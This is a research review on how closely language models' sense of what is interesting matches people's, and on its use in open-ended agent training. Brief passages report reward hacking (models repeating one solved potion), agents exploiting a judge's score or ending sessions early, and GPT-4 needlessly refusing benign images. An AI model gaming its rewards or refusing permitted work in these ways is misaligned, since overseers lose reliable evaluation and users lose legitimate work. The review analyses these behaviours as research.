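OMNI assumes that a language model has learned people's sense of what is interesting from the text they write. Zhang and colleagues checked this only against their own division of the tasks. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers had adopted the assumption without directly comparing the goals that people and language models select, and they make that comparison.

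### Choosing goals for oneself

Their test is a game in which an apprentice alchemist can brew six potions. On each turn the player picks a potion and then two or four ingredients in order. The flask fills if the sequence is right and otherwise stays empty. Each potion has a fixed recipe that the player must find by trial and error. A random guess works about once in 12 attempts for a two-ingredient potion and once in 24 for a four-ingredient one. Some recipes share a hidden structure, so solving one potion can help with another.

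After 12 practice turns with assigned potions, the player has 144 turns to brew anything they like. The player then takes a surprise test that covers each potion four times, along with two new potions whose recipes the player could work out from the others. Participants did not know about the test and earned nothing extra for learning recipes, so most of their learning was by choice.

The human results come from 175 people in an earlier experiment by Molinaro, Colas, Oudeyer and Anne Collins. To compare models with them, the researchers turned the game into text and included all earlier turns in each prompt. Five models played the game 50 times each. Four were general-purpose, and the fifth, Centaur, was fine-tuned on psychology experiments to behave like a human participant.

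One of the measures is goal entropy, which describes how evenly a player spreads turns over the potions:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{6} p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of free turns that the player spent on potion $i$. A player who always brews the same potion scores 0, one who splits the turns equally between two potions scores 0.69, and one who splits them equally among all six scores 1.79, the maximum.

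| Player | Success during free play | Success in the later test | Picked the same potion again | Goal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 1.41 |

People worked on nearly all the potions, failed often, and remembered most of what they found. GPT-5 usually found one recipe and brewed it repeatedly, so its success rate was high but it learned almost nothing else. Its median test score was 17%, or one potion in six. Qwen behaved similarly. Molinaro and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, although the only reward in the game was a full flask. Claude's behaviour is harder to explain. Its favourite potion was the first on the list in all 50 runs, and in about half of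 them it never brewed anything successfully during free play.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It repeated potions about as often as people did, had a similar preference for the easy ones, and sometimes went through all six in a regular cycle, as people do. It also learned far more than they did. But it spread its turns slightly less evenly, and it systematically tried ingredients in their listed order only about 4 times per game, compared with about 13 for people. Its 50 runs also look more like repeated games by one diligent student than games by different people. The standard deviation of its test scores was 3 percentage points, compared with 32 for people.

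No model did better than people on the two new potions, which people solved 15% of the time. On the combined measures of goal choice, every model differed more from its closest human match than people typically differed from theirs.

Two obvious remedies did little. The first was to have three of the models reason for up to 100 words before each choice. This made GPT-5 more repetitive. It filled the flask 99% of the time and repeated its last potion 98% of the time, and its test score rose only to 32%. Qwen changed more than the paper's summary suggests. It repeated itself 69% of the time instead of 94%, and its test score doubled to 38%, still far below the human score. The models could not see their earlier reasoning on later turns, which made it hard to carry out a plan.

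The second remedy was a prompt describing the player as a university student taking part in a study for course credit. GPT-5's behaviour hardly changed. Gemini's became less like people's, because it began to cycle through the six potions about ten times per game, while people did so about twice.

The pattern held when acrobatic moves or made-up words replaced the potions, although Claude learned more in the acrobatics version. It also held when GPT-5.4, a later model that can operate a web browser, played the original game on screen as people had. GPT-5.4 picked the same potion again 84% of the time, often whether or not the last attempt had worked.

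Molinaro and colleagues also tested a second game, in which the player fills a net with crabs, fish or octopuses and loses the current catch by switching to another animal. People keep pursuing a goal after switching would be better. Gemini and Qwen persisted about as long as people did, and GPT-5 persisted longer. Centaur switched too readily, although it was trained on human data. Claude abandoned its first choice in only 10 of 40 runs, once in each. Gemini again came closest to people overall, but the human data from this game were public, so they may have been in its training data.

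### Judging tasks for somebody else

In OMNI, though, the language model sorts tasks for a player who wants to learn. In the potion game, the model is told how to make potions and asked which one it would like to create, with no mention of learning. A model that takes its job to be making potions does well by repeating the recipe it knows, but this doesn't mean it would recommend the same to someone who wanted to learn. In Crafter, GPT-3 reliably labelled numerical repeats boring, which suggests that a language model can recognise pointless repetition in an agent's record even if it might repeat itself in the same way as a player.

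OMNI's learning-progress measure is a second safeguard because it drops mastered tasks even if the language model rates them as interesting. The potion game results therefore apply more to systems in which one model both judges and plays, such as Intelligent Go-Explore. Evidence on whether models judge other people's material as people do is more relevant to OMNI.

On average, language models' judgments of what is interesting come fairly close to people's. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people with some college mathematics to think about school competition problems for at least a minute each, then rate how interesting they were from 0 to 100. Twelve language models rated the same problems 20 times each. The researchers measured how well each model's average ratings predicted the average human ratings using $R^2$, the square of the correlation, which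 is 0 for no relationship and 1 for a perfect one. $R^2$ ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 across the models. Ratings from two random halves of the human group predicted each other with an $R^2$ of 0.72, so the best models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

The set had only 18 problems, including "What is 28 + 13?", which the researchers added as a dull control. Such obvious cases make agreement look higher than it would be if all the problems were reasonably good.

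Agreement is weaker for photographs. *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (Abdullahu and Grabner, 2025) compared the judgments of people and OpenAI's GPT-4o on 1,000 everyday pictures from Flickr. Both called nearly every picture interesting when shown one at a time, so the researchers instead asked which picture was more interesting in each of 2,500 pairs. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of five human raters on 66.2% of all pairs and on 73.8% of pairs where at least four raters agreed. On those clearer pairs, choosing the picture with more Flickr comments matched the majority 68% of the time, and random guessing would match it 50% of the time.

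Those percentages leave out the pairs on which GPT-4o was plainly not judging the pictures. When Abdullahu and Grabner showed each pair again in the opposite order, GPT-4o chose whichever picture came second in 36% of pairs, and they dropped those pairs from the comparison. On a dropped pair, the model agrees with people in one order and disagrees in the other, so its agreement is 50%. Including them would bring the overall figure down to

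$$0.64 \times 66.2\% + 0.36 \times 50\% \approx 60\%$$

Claude's bias toward the first potion on the list looks like the same kind of fault. It could also affect OMNI, which presents its tasks as a list, although shuffling the list and repeating the question would average out much of the effect.

### The same average, without the disagreement

A model can match people's average opinion without matching how much their opinions vary. Mishra and colleagues measured this with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change needed to turn one set of ratings into another. Suppose three people rate a problem 20, 50 and 80, and a model rates it 50 three times. Both averages are 50, but matching the human ratings requires moving one of the model's ratings down by 30 and another up by 30, so the distance is $(30 + 0 + 30)/3 = 20$.

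Two random halves of the human group were 9.5 points apart on this measure. GPT-5 was 21.2 points from people and OpenAI's o3 was 21.9. The closest single model was the small model Mistral 7B, at 12.4. This does not fit the expectation that more capable models have more human tastes, although a small model's sampled answers may vary partly because its predictions are less certain. Combining the ratings of three Mistral models with those of o3 reduced the distance to 9.1, about the same as between two groups of people. Combining GPT-5 with o3 did not help, because their ratings were similar.

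The models also seem to judge interest differently from people, who distinguish hard problems from interesting ones. Across the problems each person rated, difficulty and interest scores had an average $R^2$ of 0.47. For the reasoning models it was 0.9 or higher, so their difficulty scores nearly predict their interest scores. If such a model guided exploration, it would tend to send an agent toward difficult tasks. OMNI's learning progress would hold the agent back from hopeless tasks, but it would not correct for the model undervaluing easy tasks that are worth learning.

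In a survey at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, 48 competitors rated how important qualities such as a simple and elegant statement generally are in making a problem interesting. For each quality, their answers covered the whole range from "not important" to "very important". The researchers put the same questions to each model 50 times, and most models used only one or two of the available answers per question. Only two of the smaller Mistral models reproduced the spread of human answers well.

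Prompting a model to speak for different people doesn't reliably restore the variety in their tastes. Abdullahu and Grabner told GPT-4o that it was a man or a woman, from North America or Africa, and in one of two age groups. With stereotyped pictures, it preferred a blue car as a man and a pink flower as a woman. With everyday photographs, it gave identical answers for all eight combinations on all 116 pairs that remained after the researchers removed those affected by presentation order.

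The disagreements between models and people also differ somewhat between the two studies. In one pair of photographs, all five people preferred a bird, while GPT-4o preferred a metal sculpture of an insect all five times, citing its craftsmanship. The people were paid a cent per answer and gave reasons like "This bird is cute", so they may not have looked long enough to notice that the insect was a sculpture. With more attention, they might have made the same choice as GPT-4o, which makes it difficult to treat every disagreement as the model's mistake.

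### Inventing goals

The language models in ELLM and OMNI-EPIC have to come up with goals as well as judge them. In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2025) asked 176 people to imagine being in a living room containing a given set of ordinary objects and to invent tasks to pass the time. GPT-4o received the same request, either with no further information or with one participant's psychological profile, including their personal values and thinking style.

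People proposed a mixture of sports, household activities, relaxation, and mental or artistic pastimes. GPT-4o strongly favored mental or artistic pastimes, which made up 74% of its tasks when it was given a profile. Relaxation and household activities accounted for 32% of the human tasks and 3% to 5% of GPT-4o's. When the room contained another person, 58% of the human tasks involved playing together, such as guessing games or pillow fights, compared with 24% to 29% of GPT-4o's.

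Another 75 people then rated the tasks without knowing where they came from. They found GPT-4o's tasks more novel and more fun than the ones people had set for themselves, and also more mentally demanding and less physical. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the raters saw only GPT-4o's first task for each profile but every human task, including any that people added after running out of good ideas.

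Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's lack of a body and motives. They also suggest that training on human ratings rewards ideas that sound engaging and discourages dull ones like resting or cleaning. The second explanation is more useful here because it separates what people say is fun from what they choose to do. Knowing what people say is fun might be enough for OMNI's designers, but it would be a poor guide for a household robot, since the goals GPT-4o left out are close to the ones people would buy the robot for.

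Giving GPT-4o the profiles made no real difference. People who valued novelty over tradition produced tasks that raters found somewhat more novel and more fun, but GPT-4o did not reproduce this pattern, even though it had the same information about each person.

When a system invents its own goals, the model judging them also faces unfamiliar material. In OMNI-EPIC, a language model checks whether tasks written by a language model are interestingly new. Mishra and colleagues tested something similar by having Mistral 7B, Qwen 235B and o3 write competition problems. After the researchers removed the invalid problems, people gave the rest average scores of around 60 out of 100. The scores did not differ significantly between the three models, even though some models' taste was closer to people's than others'.

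The models were much worse at predicting which model-written problems people would like. The best correlation between a model's ratings and people's was 0.34, which was not statistically significant, compared with about 0.7 to 0.9 for problems written by people. People rated only some of the model-written problems, so the estimate is rough. A map of the problems' wording and content showed that model-written problems differ systematically from those written by people, which is one likely reason for the drop. If agreement also drops for model-written tasks for agents, OMNI-EPIC's second check uses a model's sense of interest on the kind of material where it is least reliable.

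### Picbreeder without people

A stricter test is whether models can replace people in an open-ended search. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, 2026) rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its users with vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They compared the results with 9,758 images that people had published on the original site, and with those images' ancestries.

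Each session follows the routine of the old website. The model sees 100 images from the shared archive, including the top-rated, the newest and a random selection, and either picks one to continue from or starts from scratch. It then breeds from 15 images at a time for 20 generations and publishes one image.

Separate copies of the model rate the published images from 1 to 5. The main experiments used Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran for 2,000 sessions, with six runs of each version. The researchers fixed the session length because agents that could choose when to stop published almost immediately and ended the session.

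The researchers gave each archive three scores. The first takes 1,824 names of common objects and measures how closely the best image in the archive matches each name. The other two measure variety, one by comparing the images themselves and the other by comparing one-sentence descriptions of them. For both, the researchers selected 100 images that were as different from one another as possible and calculated how large the spheres around them had to be to cover the whole archive. A larger radius means a more varied archive.

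| Who chose the images | Match to common objects | Visual variety | Variety of subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, remembering one step | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| The same, with 25% of selections random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| The same, with all selections random | 0.082 | 0.610 | 0.700 |
| No memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 |
| Memory of ten steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 |
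| Memory of the whole session | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 |
| 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 |
| 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Every decision random | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |

With the default settings (second row), Gemini's archive contained more recognisable objects than an archive built by chance, but it was hardly more varied. The archives filled with dozens of small variations on the same shape, often something like a fox or a fishbone. The family trees were lopsided because the model kept returning to the same few ancestors.

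Two of the reported lines of descent end in a car. In the human line, a face became an eye, then a frog, then the car. In the model's line, an abstract bird became a car seat, then a dashboard, a bonnet ornament and finally the car. The model settled on cars early and refined the idea, whereas the human users made the kind of jumps that led to the skull.

Random choices helped a little. When the researchers replaced a quarter of the model's selections with random ones, the images became more varied and stayed about as recognisable, but adding more randomness made them less recognisable. Even when every selection within a session was random and the model decided only which images to continue from and how to rate them, it continued to favour certain images, and the images it produced stayed closely related.

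Agents with no memory of earlier steps published duplicates, and showing them just the previous step largely prevented this. Showing them ten steps made both recognisability and variety worse, and several of those archives contained many almost photographic soda cans seen from above. The researchers suspect that reading its own earlier explanations leads an agent to keep pursuing the same goal. Variety recovered when agents could see the whole session, but the prompt for that version also told them not to publish anything redundant or boring, so the longer memory may not be the cause.

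Giving the agents different personalities produced the largest gain. A language model wrote up to 1,000 short descriptions, such as someone who acts like a bored teenager or is looking for the yellow of a lemon rind, and each session drew one at random. With ten personalities, agents tended to keep to their own narrow themes. One that was looking for the colour of terracotta published a large set of plain reddish squares. With 1,000, an agent seldom found its own earlier work in the sample and had to start from something another personality had made. The variety of subjects then matched that of the human archive, within measurement uncertainty. However, 10% to 20% of the images were busy grey patterns with no clear subject, which probably inflated the variety score because the model described each one differently.

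The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro and developed what the researchers call deeper perfectionist fixations, especially on shapes like mushrooms.

*The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, a summary by Sakana AI, where several of the researchers work, concludes that people are better than the agents at recognising a lucky accident and building on it. It also says that the agents had no explicit definition of progress. The prompt in the paper's appendix contradicts this: "Your goal is to evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects." Picbreeder's human users had no such instruction. An agent with that goal has a reason to keep refining a half-formed car, so much of the narrowness could come from the prompt rather than the model's taste. A prompt that asked only for whatever the agent found interesting would be a fairer test of OMNI's assumption.

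The experiment helps show whether human taste mattered in Picbreeder or only the absence of a shared target, which earlier studies left open. The fully random version involved no taste, and its archive was less varied than the human one and matched common objects less well. People's choices therefore contributed something beyond the absence of a target. Archive sharing and the software can't explain the gap, because the random version also shared its archive and ran the same software.

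### Seeing where something could lead

Stanley and Lehman's case for interest depends on people's sense of potential. The closest test of that sense uses Little Alchemy 2, a game in which the player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines them to discover new elements, which can also be combined. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations of the game's 720 elements produce anything, or about one in 75, so a player needs some sense of what is likely to work.

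*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) compares language models with human players on how many new elements they discovered. The human data cover 29,493 players and almost 4.7 million attempts, about 160 per player. Most of the models discovered fewer elements than people did. The exception was OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering.

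The researchers distinguish two reasons for trying a combination. One is uncertainty, since a player learns more from elements they have rarely used. The other is empowerment, meaning how many further discoveries an element is likely to lead to. Metal, for instance, should combine with many things, so it is worth having even before the player knows how to use it. People balanced the two, while the traditional models relied mainly on uncertainty.

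This weakness matters because empowerment in this sense is close to what makes something a stepping stone. Pan and colleagues found that information about uncertainty appeared in the models' earlier layers and information about empowerment in the later ones. They infer that the models settle on a choice before the information about empowerment can influence it. If so, the models contain some information about what an element could lead to but don't use it in time, and o1's success suggests that longer reasoning can help. The potion game is less encouraging, since reasoning there made GPT-5 even more repetitive.

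The Craftax experiments fit this interpretation. Before training began, Pappalardo and colleagues asked a language model which goals would help with which others, and its answers were useful. A model may be able to judge potential when asked directly and still neglect it when exploring on its own.

### One taste where there were many

Models agree with people most closely on average judgments, and OMNI uses something like an average, since one model gives one verdict on each task. That is good enough for numerical repeats, on which almost everyone would agree. It is a poor substitute for the way images were selected on Picbreeder, which never averaged its users' opinions. An image could keep evolving as long as one visitor liked it enough to continue from it.

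Suppose that 5% of visitors would continue from some unpromising donut. If 50 people see it, the probability that at least one of them does so is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$$

A judge that always gives the majority's opinion rejects the donut all 50 times. Although its verdicts would accurately reflect what most people think, the search would not have reached the skull without the donut.

When a language model judges tasks for an agent, the prior it gives the agent is a narrower version of human interest. It roughly matches the majority's opinion, leaves out most of the disagreement, and partly confuses what is interesting with what is hard. When the model has to choose, invent or explore for itself, it often has preferences that people don't share, such as for the first potion on a list or for mushrooms over every other shape. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results in the potion game show that this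 isn't inevitable. They also show that a model can be less human and more useful, since Gemini learned all six recipes when most people did not.

No study seems to have shown people an agent's record and asked them what the agent should learn next, as OMNI asks a language model. Existing studies suggest that people and models would agree on the obvious cases. The unusual cases matter more for finding stepping stones, and people would probably disagree with one another about those too, so a comparison would have to record each person's answer, not only the most popular one.

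## Whether the prior can be loosened without losing its benefit

Loosening the prior means letting the agent spend some of its training on goals that the language model rejects or never names. A few of those goals will be useful, and the rest take time away from the goals the model got right. Researchers could measure both effects by counting how many approved goals the agent still learns and how many useful goals it learns that the model left out. Nobody seems to have plotted one count against the other for ELLM or OMNI, but several experiments cover part of the curve.

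Du and colleagues propose four remedies for omissions like the wood pickaxe. Designers could add a novelty reward such as RND to ELLM's reward, describe the agent's past achievements in the prompt, write domain knowledge into the prompt, or fine-tune the language model on data from the task.

Most of these approaches make the prior more accurate without loosening it. A language model is more likely to suggest a pickaxe if its prompt includes the fact that the agent has collected wood and placed a table, and OMNI's prompts already include such a record. Domain knowledge works when somebody has it, as Qi and colleagues did for Crafter. Fine-tuning needs data that includes the missing skill or something close to it. Only the novelty reward can reinforce a skill that the language model doesn't suggest and its designers didn't think of.

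The difficulty is choosing the size of the novelty bonus. A small bonus changes nothing, and a large one makes the agent behave like an RND agent, which did less than half as well as ELLM in Crafter.

### Going somewhere interesting, then exploring

*SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) varies how strongly the agent seeks novelty depending on where it is. An agent first explores with Plan2Explore, which directs it toward whatever its own model predicts badly. GPT-4 then compares pairs of images from this run and picks the more interesting one. A small network learns to score images in a way that reproduces these choices, much as Motif did with NetHack's messages. Because GPT-4 judges images, SENSEI doesn't need a captioner.

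A new agent then explores with this score as one of its rewards. It learns a world model, which predicts what will happen next and how interesting the result will be, so it can plan toward interesting states without querying GPT-4. It also trains eight small predictors of the next state. They agree about familiar situations and disagree about unfamiliar ones, so their disagreement, $r^{\text{dis}}$, is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. With $r^{\text{sem}}$ for the interest score, the full reward is

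$$r = \begin{cases} \alpha_{\text{explore}}\, r^{\text{sem}} + \beta_{\text{explore}}\, r^{\text{dis}} & \text{if } r^{\text{sem}} \ge Q_k \\ \alpha_{\text{go}}\, r^{\text{sem}} + \beta_{\text{go}}\, r^{\text{dis}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $Q_k$ is the score that a share $k$ of recent states fall below, so it rises as the agent gets better at finding interesting states. Robodesk simulates an arm at a desk with buttons, blocks, a ball, a drawer and a sliding cabinet. There, the researchers set $k$ to 0.75. Below the threshold, interest has a weight of 1 and uncertainty a weight of 0. Above it, interest drops to 0.1 and uncertainty rises to 1.

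Suppose the threshold is 0.6. An arm waving in the air scores 0.2 for interest and earns 0.2, however unfamiliar the movement is. A gripper on the drawer handle scores 0.8, and if the predictors disagree by 0.5, it earns $0.08 + 0.5 = 0.58$. After many openings the disagreement falls to 0.1 and the reward to 0.18, so the agent has a reason to try something else. (The scores are invented.)

Sancaktar and colleagues tested SENSEI in Robodesk and in two small levels built on NetHack, where the agent must fetch a key and then open a door or a chest. No agent received a task reward while exploring. Across ten runs per method, SENSEI's agents completed both NetHack tasks more often than Plan2Explore's. In Robodesk, with three runs, they handled most objects more often. Plan2Explore mostly stretched the arm, and RND mostly moved it around the centre of the desk, where it hit buttons. When new agents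 trained on the two NetHack tasks, those that started with SENSEI's world model learned faster than those that started with Plan2Explore's or with none.

The experiments that removed or replaced parts of the method give more evidence about loosening the prior. Without the uncertainty reward, the agent in the chest level often picked up the key, walked to the chest and hovered there. Standing beside the chest with the key scored well, and opening it ended the episode. In Robodesk, the same version mostly played with the buttons, the drawer and one block, all near the arm's starting position, and neglected the objects further away.

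A fixed mixture of the two rewards didn't solve this. The researchers tried six pairs of weights, and none did better than switching. Performance depended heavily on the weights, and agents with a large weight on interest kept returning to the same few objects. With switching, all four settings they tried at least matched Plan2Explore, and none produced this repetitive behavior.

Adding novelty improved the agents even on tasks that people had designed, so loosening the prior this far did not hurt performance. But SENSEI loosens it only in situations that GPT-4 already rates as interesting. If standing at a table with wood scored highly, the uncertainty reward would probably lead an agent to make a wood pickaxe, even if nobody had suggested it. A useful routine in a low-scoring situation would get almost no reward, and in Robodesk the weight on uncertainty in such situations is exactly 0.

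The images that GPT-4 compared also limited what the agent explored. When the researchers replaced GPT-4 with hand-written rules for interestingness, agents handled objects more often, so GPT-4's judgments were noisier than the rules. Even with those rules, the agent concentrated on the cabinet and the upright block, because the arm had happened to move them while stretching in the initial data. With a richer initial dataset, the agent shifted to the ball, the drawer and the flat block. Sancaktar and colleagues suggest collecting new images from a SENSEI run for GPT-4 to compare, so that each round can build on the last.

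The researchers also ran a version in which GPT-4 wrote its own description of the desk and decided what would be interesting there. It worked about as well as the version with a human description. Some human help remained, since hand-written rules had narrowed down which Robodesk pairs GPT-4 compared. In the NetHack levels, GPT-4 sometimes refused to judge an image, citing a content violation, perhaps because the character wore a horned helmet, so the researchers redrew every character as a tourist in a Hawaiian shirt.

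### Correcting plans that only sound right

A prior can also be too loose, letting through goals that sound sensible but fail in practice. *LLM-Guided Task- and Affordance-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Luijkx, Ma and colleagues, 2025) addresses this error in robot arms. In its method, LLM-TALE, GPT-4o splits an instruction into picking and moving steps before training. Where a step is ambiguous, it lists the different ways to do it. To put a box in a cupboard, for example, the robot could grip it from the top or the side and place it upright or flat.

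The agent then learns which option works. At each step it chooses option $i$ with probability

$$p(i) \propto c_i\, e^{\beta V(s,\, g_i)}$$

where $V(s, g_i)$ is the total reward the agent expects if it aims for goal $g_i$ from its current state $s$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that estimate counts. The factor $c_i$ starts high and shrinks by a fixed percentage each time the agent picks the option, down to a minimum. Suppose the exponential term is 4 for a side grip and 1 for a top grip. With equal factors, the agent grips from the side 80% of the time. If the side grip's factor has shrunk to 0.5 and the top grip's only to 0.9, the weights are 2 and 0.9, and the share drops to 69%. Neglected options therefore keep getting tries until the agent has good evidence against them.

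A simple controller moves the arm in a straight line toward the chosen goal, and the agent learns a correction that it adds to each movement. The agent can therefore fix a bad path as well as a bad choice of grip.

In the box task, Luijkx and colleagues left the rule against tilting the box out of GPT-4o's prompt and put it in the reward. After about 50,000 steps, the agents rated side grips and upright placement best. They eventually stopped using the top grip, a grip that made it hard to place the box without spilling its contents. The researchers then moved a policy trained in simulation to a real arm. It succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts, while a controller that directly carried out GPT-4o's plans hit the cupboard every time.

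The 15 attempts are strong evidence for correcting plans, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from choosing a better grip and how much from learning a better path. In simulation, LLM-TALE learned quickly in most of the six tasks, but GPT-4o listed more than one option in only two of them, so those results don't separate the two effects either.

LLM-TALE meets one of the conditions that let AlphaGo go beyond its human prior, since results can override the language model's preferences. The other condition holds only for options on GPT-4o's list. A grip that GPT-4o never mentions cannot be selected, and the learned corrections only adjust movements around the goals it does mention. Luijkx and colleagues note that the method handles only simple shapes, such as boxes and drawer handles, and they plan to use human demonstrations for more complicated ones.

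### Reserving practice for rejected tasks

When a system has a list of tasks, designers can guarantee every rejected task some practice. Suppose they reserve a share $e$ of all training episodes for the $N$ tasks the judge rejects and divide it evenly. A given rejected task then comes up once every $N/e$ episodes. In a run of $T$ episodes, it gets

$$\frac{eT}{N} \text{ attempts}$$

If a fraction $e$ of the episodes goes to unapproved tasks, the run must be $1/(1-e)$ times as long for the agent to practice the approved tasks as much as it would with $e = 0$.

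In OMNI's Crafter experiment, a run of 100 million steps contains about 66,700 episodes if each lasts the full 1,500 steps. If 5% of episodes are reserved for the 90 numerical repeats, each repeat comes up once every 1,800 episodes, or 37 times in the run, compared with the four or five times estimated earlier for OMNI's own rule. Keeping the same number of episodes for the other tasks would make the run 5.3% longer.

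| Share reserved | Attempts per task, 90 rejected | Attempts per task, 1,113 rejected | Extra training needed for approved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 0.6 | 1.0% |
| 5% | 37 | 3 | 5.3% |
| 10% | 74 | 6 | 11.1% |
| 20% | 148 | 12 | 25.0% |

The third column adds the 1,023 impossible tasks to the reserve. The reserve's downside depends only on $e$, but its benefit to each task shrinks as the list grows. Suppose an untrained agent completes some useful rejected task by luck in 5% of attempts. With 37 attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.95^{37}$, or 85%. With 3 attempts, it is 14%.

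An agent usually won't learn a skill from 37 attempts or a single lucky success, so the reserve is more useful as a test of the judge. If the agent's success rate on a rejected task begins to rise, the system can treat the rejection as a mistake and give the task the normal weight for its learning progress. A few percent of training would then be enough to correct some false negatives, if the list is short or something else has already removed the hopeless tasks. In OMNI's main experiment the reserve would have only wasted training, because agents learned most of the numerical repeats without practising them.

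ELLM has no list of rejected goals, since the language model outputs only its suggestions. A reserve would need a second source of goals, such as random verb-object pairs, most of which make no sense.

The timing of this freedom also matters. Qi and colleagues' Crafter agents did best when they regained it late in training. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) proposes the opposite order for language models that learn to generate research ideas. Its method sometimes replaces the model's chosen action with a sampled alternative, less often as training goes on, so that the model encounters unfamiliar options before its habits settle. *CURIO* (2026) ties the freedom to the model's own preferences. A language model searching for better solutions to a problem receives a curiosity bonus only for words or word fragments outside its top choices.

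The two schedules may suit different problems. An agent with no prior knowledge of Crafter needs guidance first, whereas a language model already has learned tendencies when training starts. A moderate amount of randomness also helped in the AI version of Picbreeder, but more of it hurt.

### When the judge becomes a target

None of these remedies changes the language model that judges which tasks are interesting. Zhang and colleagues expect this to become a problem because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. If designers fine-tuned a task generator to produce tasks the model labels interesting, the generator might find tasks that get the label but aren't interesting.

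OMNI's main experiments put almost no pressure of this kind on the judge, because the agents earned rewards for completing tasks from a fixed list, not for the judge's approval. SENSEI's agents trained directly on the judge's score, and this led one of them to hover beside the chest.

Zhang and colleagues propose Open-Endedness with Human Feedback as a remedy. It starts with a language model that has already learned from text what people find interesting. People then evaluate the model's judgments of interest, and designers fine-tune it on those evaluations as often as necessary. Zhang and colleagues compare this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which can teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, something people recognise easily but find hard to define. They hope the feedback will correct bad judgments, teach the model about skills it knows little about, and adapt it to a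 particular domain.

Nobody seems to have run this full loop with a learning agent. The closest attempt comes from Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, three of whom also worked on OMNI. Their method asks people which of two solutions is more similar to a third, and leaves interest out of the question. The answers train a map in which similar solutions lie close together. If a person says that solution 1 resembles solution 2 more than solution 3, training reduces

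$$\max\big(0,\; m + D(z_1, z_2) - D(z_1, z_3)\big)$$

where $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ are the solutions' positions on the map, $D$ is distance and $m$ is a margin. The loss reaches zero once solution 3 is further from solution 1 than solution 2 is, by at least the margin. The search divides the map into cells and keeps the best solution it has found in each, so a mediocre solution survives if nothing better resembles it. As the search finds new kinds of solution, the method collects new judgements and redraws the map.

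Ding and colleagues measured how many of the possible positions a robot arm and a maze-running robot reached at any time during the search.

| How the search measured difference | Robot arm | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns found automatically in the data (best of four versions) | 63.2% | 46.7% |
| Judgements collected once, at the start | 62.7% | 37.9% |
| Judgements collected throughout | 77.3% | 51.3% |
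| The robot's true position | 79.5% | 52.7% |

These results support Zhang and colleagues' advice to keep updating the judge, because judgements collected once went out of date. They provide little evidence about feedback from people, though, because the researchers simulated the feedback by computing it from the robots' true positions.

In a third experiment, the feedback was closer to real opinions because it came from a model trained on people's similarity judgements. The method used this feedback to search for varied pictures from an image generator. When 50 people compared the results with ordinary output, 67% of responses rated the new pictures as more varied, against 25% for the ordinary ones, and 58% preferred the new pictures, against 32%. Feedback about difference can therefore widen a search without making people like the results less. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) also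 reports that learning from people's judgements made solutions more diverse by human standards.

Both methods need a separate quality score, such as how well a picture matches its description, to decide which solution to keep in each cell. An agent exploring without a task has no such score, so somebody would still have to judge which of its new skills are worth keeping.

### What the feedback would teach

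Whether human feedback widens the prior probably depends on what people are asked. Any Crafter player could point out the missing wood pickaxe, so feedback should help with omissions that are obvious to people who know the environment. It is less likely to help with unusual skills, because the people giving feedback wouldn't think of them either.

Asking people to rate how interesting something is could make the prior narrower. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier research that traced the sameness of language models' writing partly to human preference data, because people tend to favour familiar text. But it also found that although post-training made a model's writing more predictable, it barely shifted the model's preferences as a judge toward predictable writing. If that carries over from writing to goals, feedback could narrow a goal generator like ELLM's more than a judge like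 OMNI's.

The method of fine-tuning also seems to matter. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises research in which training on examples preserved the variety of a model's answers, while training on preferences between answers reduced it. After preference training, the answers to 40% to 79% of the questions in one test all meant much the same thing. Du and colleagues' proposal to fine-tune on task data therefore seems more likely to preserve variety than a loop that rewards whatever people prefer, though nobody seems to have compared the two on goals for an agent.

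Training a judge on human feedback does not protect it from gaming. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested models trained on people's preferences by giving them answers altered to isolate superficial features. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The cases were chosen to expose these biases, so the usual error rate may be much lower, but a system that optimises against a judge will tend to find such cases. The proposed repair is to add training examples in which the superficially attractive answer is the worse one.

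A designer who wants feedback to widen the prior could keep each person's answer instead of the average. If ten people look at each task and the system approves any task that at least one of them would pursue, a stepping stone that appeals to 5% of people, like the donut on Picbreeder, passes about 40% of the time. But a trivial task that appeals to 1% passes about 10% of the time, so roughly 9 of OMNI's 90 numerical repeats would get through. That seems a minor drawback, given how well ELLM's agents coped with senseless suggestions.

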